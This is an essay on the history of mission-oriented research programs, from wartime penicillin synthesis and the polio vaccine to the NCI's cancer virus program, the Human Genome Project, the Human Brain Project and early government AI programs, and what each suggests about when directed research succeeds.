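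Chemists had lacked a gentle way to close the beta-lactam ring. Its four atoms are held in a strained shape, so the ring breaks easily. FutureLearn's *An Introduction to Penicillin* explains that chemists could make the molecule with this ring still open fairly easily, but closing it had baffled the wartime researchers. To close it, they had to join an acid group to a nitrogen atom, which removes a molecule of water and creates an amide bond. The usual ways of forcing this reaction were harsh enough to damage the rest of the molecule.

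Sheehan solved this with compounds called carbodiimides, which take up the water themselves, so the bond can form under mild conditions. Carreira and Richter (2019), in *Synthesis of Penicillin V*, note that he invented this method before he completed the synthesis. He had also found a new way to shield a nitrogen atom so that it wouldn't react at the wrong time. Both methods were useful for making peptides, short chains of amino acids that include some hormones.

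Sheehan's small, free group succeeded where a thousand directed chemists had failed, but it had more time and started with more information. Sheehan worked on the problem for nine years, while the American synthesis contracts lasted only about two. He also knew the structure from the start and could consult a 1,094-page summary of the wartime research. It isn't clear that a thousand chemists could have done his nine years of work in two, because he had to invent new methods before he could use them. But we don't know what a directed program would have achieved if it had continued after 1945 with the structure known.

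The two efforts also had different standards of success. The wartime program needed a cheaper source of penicillin than mold. Sheehan's 1957 synthesis never provided one, so it too would have counted as a failure by OSRD's standard. Manufacturers still grow penicillin by fermentation and then alter it chemically to make other antibiotics, as *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology* describes. But the wartime program achieved quite a lot by a chemist's standard. Sampat quotes Swann's judgment that its findings "paved the way" for the penicillin syntheses of the 1950s, which led to valuable new drugs.

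I think the clearest difference between the two is who decided when to stop. Once fermentation could supply the drug, the government had no reason to keep paying for synthesis, so it was sensible to stop. Sheehan still had a reason to continue. In a passage from his memoir that MIT News reproduces, he wrote that he knew someone would eventually solve the problem, and "I wanted to be that person." His goal was as definite as any mission's, but he had chosen it himself, so he could keep pursuing it after the practical need had ended.

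### Where the wartime model applies

Money paid for the Manhattan Project's factories, but it probably doesn't explain why the earlier research on the bomb succeeded and the research on synthetic penicillin did not. OSRD's fission research cost about $19 million, close to Time's estimate for penicillin synthesis. By the time the Army took over, physicists had a working chain reaction and three plausible ways to produce material for a bomb, while the chemists had penicillin's structure and traces of the synthetic drug.

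Problem maturity seems a better explanation, and OSRD's vaccine research gives it some support. Before the war, scientists had isolated the influenza virus and shown that a vaccine was feasible. Two years after OSRD's medical committee began work, the country could produce 10 million doses for the Army. Work on an anthrax vaccine made less progress, which Sampat attributes partly to a lack of earlier basic research. These are only a few cases, and historians who know which programs succeeded may be quick to judge the science behind them mature.

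Gross and Sampat think the OSRD model is most useful in acute crises, when delay does great harm and many problems need research at once. They argue that people who call for a new Manhattan Project, as some have for clean energy, COVID-19 and now AI alignment, often choose the wrong part of the wartime effort to copy. The Manhattan Project had one product and one customer, while OSRD ran dozens of programs for many users, adjusted its methods to each problem and coordinated the results. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) points out that the American government had a crash program for COVID-19 vaccines but none for diagnostic tests, treatments or safety in schools and workplaces.

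They are careful not to generalize too far from this. Climate technology, for example, has to suit private companies and households around the world, whereas OSRD mainly served the armed forces. Much of the evidence also comes from people who helped run OSRD and wanted it to be remembered well. OSRD's leaders also mostly avoided basic research. James Conant, one of its top administrators, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." OSRD's leaders made an exception for fission, and paid for fundamental research with no clear timetable because the possible benefit was so large.

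## Polio vaccine and the search for cancer viruses

Two American campaigns of the mid-twentieth century organized medical research around a single product, a vaccine. The polio campaign produced one in 1955. Its success encouraged the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, to start a program in 1964 that became the Special Virus Cancer Program. That program never produced a cancer vaccine, but it contributed to the discovery that normal genes can cause cancer.

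### Working through the obstacles to a polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had contracted polio as an adult, set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to find a practical way to prevent the paralysis that polio causes. The public funded the foundation through small donations, which totaled nearly $19 million in 1945.

Scientists already knew that a virus caused polio, that it paralyzed people by damaging their nerve cells, and that monkeys could catch it. Even so, ten years of work produced no method of prevention worth testing. *Progress in Research on Poliomyelitis* (Weaver, 1953), by the foundation's research director, gives several reasons. Researchers had inherited the false beliefs that there was only one type of poliovirus, that it could multiply only in nerve cells, and that it entered the body through the nose. Monkeys were expensive, so researchers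 often used one or two in experiments that needed dozens. Others studied viruses that were easier to work with, hoping to learn about polio indirectly. Those viruses were poor proxies, and the researchers learned much more about them than about polio.

From 1948 the foundation held frequent off-the-record conferences with small groups of its grantees. Each group decided what it most needed to find out, designed the experiments and looked for someone willing to run them. The table shows three of the obstacles they dealt with.

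| Obstacle | What the foundation paid for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments used too few monkeys | A center that housed 3,000 monkeys and could supply more than 20,000 a year | Larger experiments that laboratories could compare |
| Nobody knew how many types of poliovirus there were | Three years of testing, at a cost of more than $1.37 million | Three types, with no immunity from one to another |
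| Nobody knew whether antibodies protected people | A field trial of gamma globulin, an extract of antibodies from adult blood | Protection for about six weeks, even from small amounts |

Typing virus strains is the best example here of what mission-oriented research can achieve. A vaccine against only one of the three types would have left children exposed to the other two, so researchers had to find out how many types there were. But the work meant repeating the same procedures on one virus after another, seven days a week, and few scientists would have chosen it out of curiosity. The foundation recruited Jonas Salk, who had recently set up a virus laboratory in Pittsburgh, to do some of it, according to the Science History Institute's *Jonas Salk and Albert Bruce Sabin*. Weaver also made it easier for universities to accept such large projects. *The Cost of Slashing Indirect Costs of Research*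 describes how he introduced payments in 1950 for overheads such as buildings and secretaries.

Weaver thought group planning worked only if scientists could pursue, without penalty, ideas the group disagreed with, and if nobody treated them as employees. He was describing his own program to its trustees, so he had reason to present it favorably, but he was frank about the failures of its first decade.

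### Growing the virus in a test tube

The solution to the largest obstacle came from outside this plan. Researchers could get poliovirus only from the nervous tissue of infected monkeys, which yielded too little for mass production. Traces of nerve tissue in a vaccine could also cause the body to attack its own brain tissue. A vaccine therefore required another way to grow the virus.

John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins, working in Boston, found a way to grow poliovirus in tissue other than nerve. The foundation partly funded their laboratory through a five-year grant for basic research on viruses, but none of them was working on polio. *Polio* (Emrich and Richter, 2021) explains that Enders was studying mumps, Weller chickenpox and Robbins infant diarrhea, and that all three were trying to grow their viruses outside the body. Weller had some flasks of human embryonic skin and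 muscle tissue left over from a chickenpox experiment, and at Enders's suggestion he added poliovirus from the laboratory's freezer. The virus grew. They then put their other work aside and grew all three types of poliovirus.

They published the first result in 1949. Virologists could now produce as much virus as they needed, free of nerve tissue, and test for virus or antibodies in less than a quarter of the time it took with monkeys. Weaver called the method the "keystone" of polio research and doubted that, without it, the foundation could have found a practical way to control the disease in the foreseeable future.

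The discovery depended on earlier work as well as the luck of having leftover flasks. Weller had already learned to keep tissue alive longer by regularly changing its nutrient fluid. Other researchers, some of them on foundation grants, had found poliovirus in the human gut, which gave the team a reason to try tissue other than nerve. The team's grant didn't mention polio, though it may have been the foundation's best investment. A tracing study like Hindsight or TRACES could classify the discovery either way, because a mission-oriented foundation paid for it and the scientists chose the question.

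In the fall of 1949 Salk asked Enders for a sample. Enders at first refused because his group was considering its own vaccine. His younger colleagues wanted to pursue it, but Enders thought vaccine work belonged in industry, and the group shared its cultures and methods with Salk. In January 1953 Weaver told the trustees that they seemed to have all the scientific principles and tools they needed. The problem had gone from immature to fairly mature in about four years.

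### The 1954 trial and the Cutter incident

Salk grew poliovirus in tissue culture and killed it with formaldehyde. After a pilot study with 15,000 children, Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan led a trial with nearly two million. The trial cost more than $17 million, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists.

In some areas of the trial, children randomly received either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither their families nor their doctors knew which. In others, second graders were offered the vaccine, and Francis's team compared them with first and third graders, who got no injection. The randomized areas gave the clearest answer, with 33 of the roughly 200,000 vaccinated children developing paralytic polio, compared with 115 of the roughly 200,000 who received the placebo.

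The trial had to be this large because paralysis was rare. With 2,000 children in each group, Francis could have expected about one case among those on the placebo. The trial also needed a placebo group because children whose parents refused to take part had less polio than children who got the placebo. As Weaver had described, most children in places with poor sanitation were exposed to the virus early and developed antibodies, so paralysis was less common there. This probably explains the difference, since poorer families were also less likely to volunteer. Comparing vaccinated volunteers with everyone else would have made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

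Francis announced the result on April 12, 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine within a day. On April 27 Cutter Laboratories in California had to withdraw its vaccine because some batches contained live virus. Those batches paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists several causes, including a highly virulent strain, incomplete killing of the virus and poor safety tests. Regulators couldn't check every batch and relied on the manufacturers. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had warned before the trial that Salk's method of killing the virus was unreliable. Wyeth's vaccine also caused 37 cases of polio, but the report on them stayed confidential.

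The trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but it couldn't show that every company would make later batches properly. Manufacturing and regulation failed, and political pressure for speed made the failure worse, but the trial's result still held. Paralytic cases in the United States peaked at more than 21,000 in 1952 and fell rapidly once Salk's vaccine and then Albert Sabin's live one came into use, according to *Epidemics to eradication*.

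### Planning a vaccine for an unknown virus

The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that the polio campaign influenced cancer research in two ways. It persuaded officials that they could reach an ambitious medical goal if they spent enough, and it left skilled polio virologists looking for a new problem. Some of them moved to cancer research.

Viruses were known to cause cancer in several animals. Peyton Rous had used a virus to transmit tumors between chickens in 1911, and Ludwik Gross had done the same with leukemia in mice in 1953. NCI officials hoped that similar viruses caused human cancers and that vaccines could prevent them. The best candidate in 1964 was the Epstein-Barr virus, which researchers had found in a childhood cancer in Africa, but nobody had shown that it caused the disease. Scheffler searched the scientific literature and congressional testimony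 for a discovery or consensus that justified such a large program, but found neither and concluded that people hadn't even agreed that human cancer viruses existed.

The officials argued for going ahead anyway because cancer was killing so many people that more could die while they waited for proof. They wanted to prepare every stage at once, from finding a virus to mass-producing the vaccine, which would have saved years if the theory had been right. This resembled building pilot plants for all five routes to the atomic bomb before any had worked, but physicists already had good evidence for a chain reaction when they made that decision.

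Managers planned the program using what they called the "Convergence Technique", a set of methods from the defense and space industries. Their master plan was a chart of boxes and arrows showing the "research logic flow" toward a vaccine. *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reports that the program's working scientists considered the charts absurd but harmless. The contracts mattered more than the charts because they let managers tell laboratories what to work on.

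The program began with $10 million in 1964 and had a budget of $49 million by fiscal 1972. MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the NCI's spending on cancer viruses over 15 years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the Human Genome Project received. This total probably includes more than the program's contracts, because even $49 million in each of the 15 years would come to only about $4.3 billion in 2017 dollars.

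The National Cancer Act of December 1971, for which the activist Mary Lasker had campaigned, gave the NCI more money and more freedom to use contracts. The institute's total budget grew from $400 million to more than $800 million by 1976, according to The Cancer Letter.

### Contracts and their critics

Three branch chiefs controlled most of the program's money. Wade reports that each had at least as much to spend as the committee that reviewed virology grants for the entire NIH. Advisory panels reviewed the contracts, but their members had little independence. Robert Huebner was the most influential of the three chiefs. On his panel, five members held contracts from him, a sixth held one from another branch chief, and two more were NCI staff, which left one independent scientist. On one panel, an abstention counted with the majority, and anyone who voted against a contract had to justify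 the vote in writing.

In the second half of 1971, scientists in the program announced three candidates for a human cancer virus. Huebner's side of the program soon concluded that the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, although later tests made this less certain. Rivals dismissed the second, from Huebner's contractors, as a cat virus. The third team announced its virus in direct response to the second announcement. The program had a strong incentive to make such announcements because it needed to report progress to Congress, and it had no agreed standard for when a claim was good enough.

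In 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarizes the committee's report. The committee found that the program's procedures were "full of conflicts of interest". It also found that the program's targets had become fuzzy while its funds kept growing, so that the program seemed to have become an end in itself. In fiscal 1972 the program spent $42 million on 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each, while the NCI's other virology money went to 100 grants averaging $70,000. The committee recommended ending all the contracts over three years, opening the program to new proposals and giving outside scientists a majority on the panels.

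The committee's main complaint was that a few insiders chose who did the research and were rarely overruled. It did not object to the program's goal or budget. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it wanted the program to keep encouraging collaboration, supplying standard viruses and cells, and running large screening projects that would never win ordinary grants.

### Why the polio approach did not transfer

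Polio researchers started with a proven cause, so each answer narrowed the problem. Once they knew there were three types of virus, for example, they knew what a vaccine had to contain. Negative results in the cancer program did much less to test its main assumption, because there was always another kind of virus to try. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by one of the program's contractors, describes a survey of cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, a common family that causes tumors in hamsters. The survey found nothing, so the group sensibly moved on to retroviruses, the family that includes the chicken and mouse cancer viruses.

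Positive results were also hard to interpret. A virus in a tumor might have caused it, infected it later or contaminated the sample, and scientists couldn't infect people to find out which. A vaccine trial would have been slow because many cancers develop over decades, whereas Francis could count polio cases after one summer.

The polio foundation also had several routes to its goal. Its researchers were working on killed vaccines, weakened live vaccines and drugs, and if one failed, the others might still have worked. Nearly all of the cancer program's contracts depended on the assumption that viruses cause much human cancer, so adding contracts could do little if that assumption was wrong. The NCI as a whole did not depend entirely on it, though. The program's $49 million was roughly an eighth of the NCI's budget, and the institute also spent heavily on testing drugs.

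The assumption was partly right. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* dates the discovery of HTLV-1, a retrovirus that causes a rare leukemia, to 1980, and that of two papillomaviruses in cervical cancer to 1983. MIT News attributes about one in six cancers to viruses, although that is closer to the usual estimate for all infections, including bacterial ones. Researchers in the program had hoped to find a much more general cause, but most cancers have no known viral cause.

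A narrow view of the mission may also have made a real opportunity look less important. At a meeting of NCI advisers in 1978, Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because of new evidence linking the virus to liver cancer. In Scheffler's account, the virologist David Baltimore replied that preventing liver cancer in Africa wouldn't meet the institute's mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the most effective ways to prevent cancer.

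### Who paid for the discoveries about cancer genes

The program's defenders point to what scientists learned about genes while studying cancer viruses. The first big discovery was reverse transcriptase. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but retroviruses carry their genes as RNA and use this enzyme to copy them back into DNA. Howard Temin had argued for years that they must do something like this, and in 1970 he and David Baltimore independently found the enzyme.

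Neither Baltimore nor Temin was receiving money from the program. Baltimore (1970), in *Viral RNA-dependent DNA Polymerase*, acknowledges grants from the US Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society. But he also thanks three scientists, including program leaders George Todaro and Frank Rauscher, for help in providing the mouse leukemia virus. Their help was useful but probably not essential, since Temin found the same enzyme in a chicken virus. Scientists would very likely have known about reverse transcriptase in 1970 without the program.

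The program did more to speed up the work that followed. It supplied $4.5 million worth of virus to researchers studying the enzyme, and Huebner claimed that discoveries were coming 10 to 20 times faster as a result. Other scientists told Wade that ordinary grants would have produced slower but sounder work. One person close to the program thought grants could have funded the same work for a sixth to a tenth of the cost, though neither side had a way to test its estimate.

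In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt traced src, the gene that allows Rous's chicken virus to cause tumors, to a normal chicken gene that the virus had picked up. They used reverse transcriptase to make a radioactive DNA copy of src and found that the copy matched DNA in healthy birds. This meant that a cell's own genes could cause cancer if something changed them, even without a virus.

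The program contributed more here. In an interview for the NIH (1995), Varmus recalled that the San Francisco laboratory had a large NIH grant, money from the American Cancer Society and a contract through Huebner's program. He considered the contract "slightly tainted" because the laboratory had faced less competition for it, but said that it "kept us pretty well supported." The program also sent concentrated Rous virus every week, more than the laboratory could have grown itself.

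It may also have supplied part of the motivation. Huebner and Todaro had proposed that animals inherit the genes of ancient viruses, including a cancer gene that radiation or chemicals can switch on. Varmus remembered wanting to test this idea, but Bishop thought it had hardly influenced them. The experiment showed that the gene had originally come from the cell, not a virus. Varmus considered the theory fundamentally wrong but legitimate to propose.

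Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the program's work led directly to the theory that overturned its premise. They make a good case that the program supplied important materials and ideas. But the decisive experiment came from a laboratory that had several funders and whose leaders had chosen the question themselves. Varmus had never expected viruses to be a major cause of human cancer. He studied them because they had few genes, which made it easier to find the one that caused a tumor.

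NIH records suggest that research often strays from the subject of its grant, so any large program should produce some by-products. This program's by-products were exceptionally important, but the same money might have supported several other laboratories like Varmus's. In June 1974 two Nobel laureates, Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria, charged on television that the money to expand cancer research was coming out of basic research, and The Cancer Letter reports that the NCI's advisory board partly agreed.

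### The head start on HIV

Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, and by 1983 a French team had isolated HIV, a retrovirus, after detecting reverse transcriptase in a patient's cells. AZT, the first approved drug against HIV, blocks that enzyme. If the epidemic had begun twenty years earlier, nobody would have known to look for the enzyme or for a drug that blocks it.

In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Carl Baker gives the program much of the credit for this head start. Baker directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972, so this is an insider's defense, but others have made similar claims. He quotes the NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who said the money for cancer virus research had made it possible to recognize that a virus caused AIDS. Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading official for infectious disease research, traced knowledge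 of AIDS to earlier work on viral genes, cellular genes and cancer.

The program probably helped, because it had paid for large supplies of retroviruses and for many people to learn to work with them. But Fauci's statement covers scientists on grants as well as contractors, and the enzyme that revealed HIV was a grant-funded discovery. How much the program helped also depended on an epidemic that nobody had predicted. Its research would have been much less useful against AIDS if a different kind of virus had caused the disease.

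## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

When Congress expanded cancer research in the 1970s, Kornberg and Luria complained that the money was coming out of basic research. Many scientists later made the same complaint about two other large biology programs. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set out to sequence all human DNA and finished two years early. When the Human Brain Project began in 2013, its founder promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, but the project later gave up that aim.

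### The campaign against the genome project

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. The American government planned to read them all in 15 years for $3 billion. Early in 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, started a letter campaign to stop the project. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 writers from 33 institutions who all objected to the cost. Some thought the work would be too repetitive to train young scientists. One pointed out that about 95 percent of the genome doesn't code for proteins and called it junk "as far as we can tell". The Nobel laureate Christian Anfinsen preferred to start with the parts of the genome related to disease. Bernard Davis, another critic, disliked that an administrator at the Department of Energy had proposed the project, rather than geneticists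 with a pressing need.

The writers had reason to worry about money. The NIH made about 6,450 new and renewed research grants in 1987 and expected to make only about 4,630 in 1990. But this was largely because it had begun making longer grants, which left less money free each year, and the total number of grants it was supporting had risen slightly, to about 20,000. The genome project's budget was growing fast. Anderson's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* reports a request for $128 million, up from $53 million. Even at $200 million a year, the project would have cost only as much as about 980 average NIH grants.

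### Goals that anyone could count

Reading a single base of DNA still cost several dollars when the project began, so its managers put off large-scale human sequencing. They first paid for maps of the genome, cheaper sequencing methods and the sequencing of smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a roundworm. In 1996 the American genome institute began pilot projects to test large-scale human sequencing, and it didn't move to full-scale sequencing until 1999. The table compares some of the project's goals with its results.

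| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markers on the genetic map | 600 to 1,500 | 3,000 by 1994 |
| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 by 1998 |
| Bases finished per year | 500 million | More than 1.4 billion by 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | 25 cents or less | Less than 9 cents by 2002 |
| Error rate | At most 1 in 10,000 bases | Met by 2003 |
| Share of the gene-containing sequence finished | 95% | 99% by 2003 |

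Laboratories checked one another's data to measure the error rate, so a center couldn't look productive by working carelessly. The maps also made it possible to divide the work by showing where large fragments of DNA belonged on each chromosome. Unlike the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw example, a laboratory could take a set of pieces that fit together.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. Celera skipped most of the mapping and instead broke the whole genome into small pieces, sequenced them and used computers to put them in order. The public project responded by moving its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and adding a rough draft as an earlier goal. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. Celera had also used the public project's data, which laboratories released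 within a day of producing it, so we can't tell how well its method would have worked alone. But the competition did speed up the public project, which was possible because everyone could see who was ahead.

### The sequence and the promised medicine

The public project announced in April 2003 that it had finished. Utz puts the final cost close to the original $3 billion, although the exact total is hard to determine. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't read. Another group completed the genome in 2022.

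Scientists now know that some of the supposed junk DNA helps control genes. Work on the Human Genome Project was as repetitive as the critics had expected, but it attracted mathematicians and computer engineers as well as technicians. Janet Stavnezer, who had written the letter about junk, later called the Human Genome Project "a most important and wonderful project".

The medical benefits came much more slowly than the project's supporters had promised. In 1999 Francis Collins, director of the American genome institute, described an imaginary doctor's visit in 2010 in which a healthy young man takes a set of genetic tests and gets a plan for preventing the diseases he is most likely to develop. In 2010 Collins wrote that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest. Most common diseases involve many genes with small effects, so doctors couldn't tell from the sequence who would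 fall ill or how to treat them.

The Human Genome Project measured its progress toward a sequence, which was only a proxy for better health. The sequence was still a good goal because researchers could use it for many purposes nobody had planned. But Anfinsen's targeted approach might have helped some patients sooner.

### The promise of a simulated brain

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM to simulate a small column of rat brain. In 2009 he told a public audience that within ten years he could simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses that connect them. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* says this appealed to the European Commission, which wanted large projects that would help European industry catch up in computing. A secret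 jury of 25 experts, few of them neuroscientists, chose Markram's Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene from six finalists.

The formal proposal was more cautious. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), it aimed to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who took part in the project's early phase, recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants thought from the start that a full simulation in ten years was unlikely. They joined anyway, partly because they didn't expect another chance at funding on this scale.

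The Human Brain Project's planned budget was €1 billion over ten years, about half of it from the European Commission. Scientists were supposed to raise the rest, mainly from national governments. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

### The 2014 revolt

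In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, from the core program. The leaders of 18 laboratories resigned. On July 7 more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter criticizing the project's management and scientific direction. The letter had about 750 signatures by September, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), and later passed 800. The signatories pledged to boycott the partner projects, which were meant to supply about half the budget.

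A mediation committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. In its March 2015 report, the committee found that Markram and other board members had benefited from their own funding decisions, and that Markram belonged to every advisory board he reported to. The cancer virus program had similar conflicts of interest. The committee recommended setting fewer and more achievable goals, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and holding open calls for outside researchers.

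Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the project's board had already voted on February 26 to dissolve the executive committee. The scientific leadership later moved to Jülich in Germany, under the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts. The main product became EBRAINS, an online platform of brain maps, data and simulation tools. By 2023 the project's scientists were writing that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use.

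Bad management clearly did a lot of damage, but it probably wasn't the main reason the Human Brain Project failed to simulate a brain. The project had eight years left after the reorganization and never came close. The graphene project, which had the same funder and planned budget, delivered 60 to 70 percent of its promised applications, according to Frégnac. The graphene project was less centralized, which may have helped, but it also started with a known material and had to find uses for it.

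The reorganized project didn't offer scientists much job security either, despite its ten-year budget. Frégnac reports that employment contracts were shorter on average than those on ordinary grants. By Manso's reasoning, short contracts would have discouraged exploration.

### Whether anyone could test a simulated brain

Supporters of the Human Brain Project answered its critics by pointing out that biologists had also opposed the genome project and been wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems, whereas the brain simulations had no biological hypotheses to test. This seems right. The genome project's critics mostly argued that the sequence wasn't worth the money, but they and its supporters could have agreed on whether a laboratory had read a stretch of DNA correctly. Neuroscientists had no comparable standard for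 judging whether a simulated brain was correct.

A detailed brain simulation has a huge number of adjustable values, so a team could probably tune several very different models until the cells in each fired in the same realistic rhythms. A match with the data used for tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the brain does.

A better test of a model is whether it can predict something new. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model trained on mouse neurons' responses to natural videos and then tested on other kinds of images. Human Brain Project researchers built models from the brain scans of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. A French trial with 356 patients was designed to test whether these models made surgery more successful. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results in 2024.

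These tests can show that a model is useful for predicting visual responses or planning surgery, but not that a simulation of an entire human brain is right in every cell. Researchers had no complete map of a human brain's connections to build such a simulation from, and they can't record every neuron in a living person to check it. Frégnac also complains that the project filled gaps in its data with predictions, some based on earlier predictions. A simulation that matched such data might only be matching the output of another simulation.

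### Mapping the wiring

Other neuroscientists chose a narrower goal, mapping the neurons in a piece of brain and the synapses between them. They cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then proofread the traces, correcting the software's mistakes. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped a fruit fly's whole brain this way (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024), and Bae, Baptiste and colleagues mapped part of a mouse's (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025).

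| | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Whole brain | About a cubic millimeter of visual cortex |
| Cells | 139,255 neurons | More than 200,000 cells |
| Synapses | 54.5 million | About 500 million |
| Proofreading | All the neurons | Some of the neurons |
| Recorded activity | None | About 75,000 neurons |

The fly team could measure its own errors. When proofreaders went over 826 neurons again, the original versions scored 99.2 percent for accuracy. The map was incomplete, since the team had attached only about 45 percent of the receiving ends of synapses to a proofread neuron, but anyone using the map can see this figure and allow for it.

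The fly project began with images that an earlier group had made public. At first, laboratories around the world proofread mainly the neurons they wanted to study. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, helped by volunteers, then did most of the rest. The proofreading took about 33 person-years in total. This was a sensible way to combine curiosity-driven and mission-oriented work, because the central teams covered neurons that no laboratory had chosen. Several funders, including the NIH and the British charity Wellcome, paid for the project.

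The mouse project was more directed. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the neurons of one mouse while it watched videos. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices over 12 days, with staff supervising the machine around the clock, and spent six months photographing them. Princeton researchers traced the neurons. The main funder was IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It hoped that studying the cortex would improve machine learning, but whether it did is much harder to check than whether the map is accurate.

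Some of the NIH's money for this kind of work came through its BRAIN Initiative, which had also faced opposition when President Obama announced it in 2013. The NIH responded by asking 15 neuroscientists to spend a year working out the initiative's goals in public workshops. They decided it should focus on developing tools for measuring the brain, and many teams competed for the grants.

A wiring map gives researchers something to test ideas against, though it doesn't explain how a brain works, just as a genome sequence doesn't explain a disease. Bae and colleagues report, for example, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect with one another, both within and between visual areas. The methods are far from ready for the human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. At the fly project's rate, proofreading a human wiring map would take 20 million person-years.

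### What the Human Brain Project left behind

The project's defenders say that it left Europe with shared infrastructure for brain research. Amunts says this was planned from the start, and the wording of the original proposal supports that. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. In March 2023, the European Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the competition and granted the money in January 2024.

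The evaluation by Pipa and colleagues for the Commission is very favorable. It lists more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a detailed atlas of the human brain. EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users at about 1,500 institutions by September 2023. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, but it had set the targets itself, and the ones it exceeded were mainly counts of institutions using or contributing to the platform. The evaluators found that its clinical data platform had few users and that its work on AI was fragmented. They acknowledge that scientists still don't fully understand the human brain, but they don't ask why the promised simulation never appeared.

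Frégnac thinks the Human Brain Project's overall productivity is hard to judge, because its objectives kept changing and the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases. It is also hard to say how much of the infrastructure would exist without the project, because several of the main simulation programs and both of its brain-inspired computers began in earlier projects. The Human Brain Project turned the computers into services that outsiders could use and connected many of the tools, which scientists on ordinary grants have little reason to do. That is a real contribution, but the number of users doesn't show whether they discovered anything they would otherwise have missed.

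The Human Brain Project's infrastructure is a good argument for funding research infrastructure, but a weak defense of the project's original promise. The Commission could have asked for shared data and tools in 2013 and judged the project by whether scientists found them useful, though it might not have paid as much for them. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have received its money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the revolt, says that politicians, officials and scientists all had reasons to exaggerate when so much money was at stake. The genome project's supporters also exaggerated its medical benefits, but that project had a genome sequence to deliver as well.

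## Government AI programs and the rise of neural networks

Thirty years before the Human Brain Project, Japan and the United States each began a ten-year program to build intelligent computers. Neither program produced the promised machine. The approach that later succeeded was the artificial neural network, software that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units loosely modeled on brain cells. The researchers who developed it worked on small budgets for much of this time, after most of their colleagues had given up on the idea.

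### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It ended in 1994 and cost about ¥57 billion, or $320 million. The plan allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype. The prototype was supposed to make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation could make about 100,000.

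The project's planners bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving what follows from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father and that a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. They wanted to run such programs on large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once to make them fast enough.

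But logic programming and parallel processing turned out hard to combine. An ordinary logic program tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. Going back is awkward when other processors may already have used the first rule's result. The project therefore adopted languages in which the program commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. This made parallel programs practical, but a program could miss an answer that followed from its own rules, so the project lost much of the benefit of using logic.

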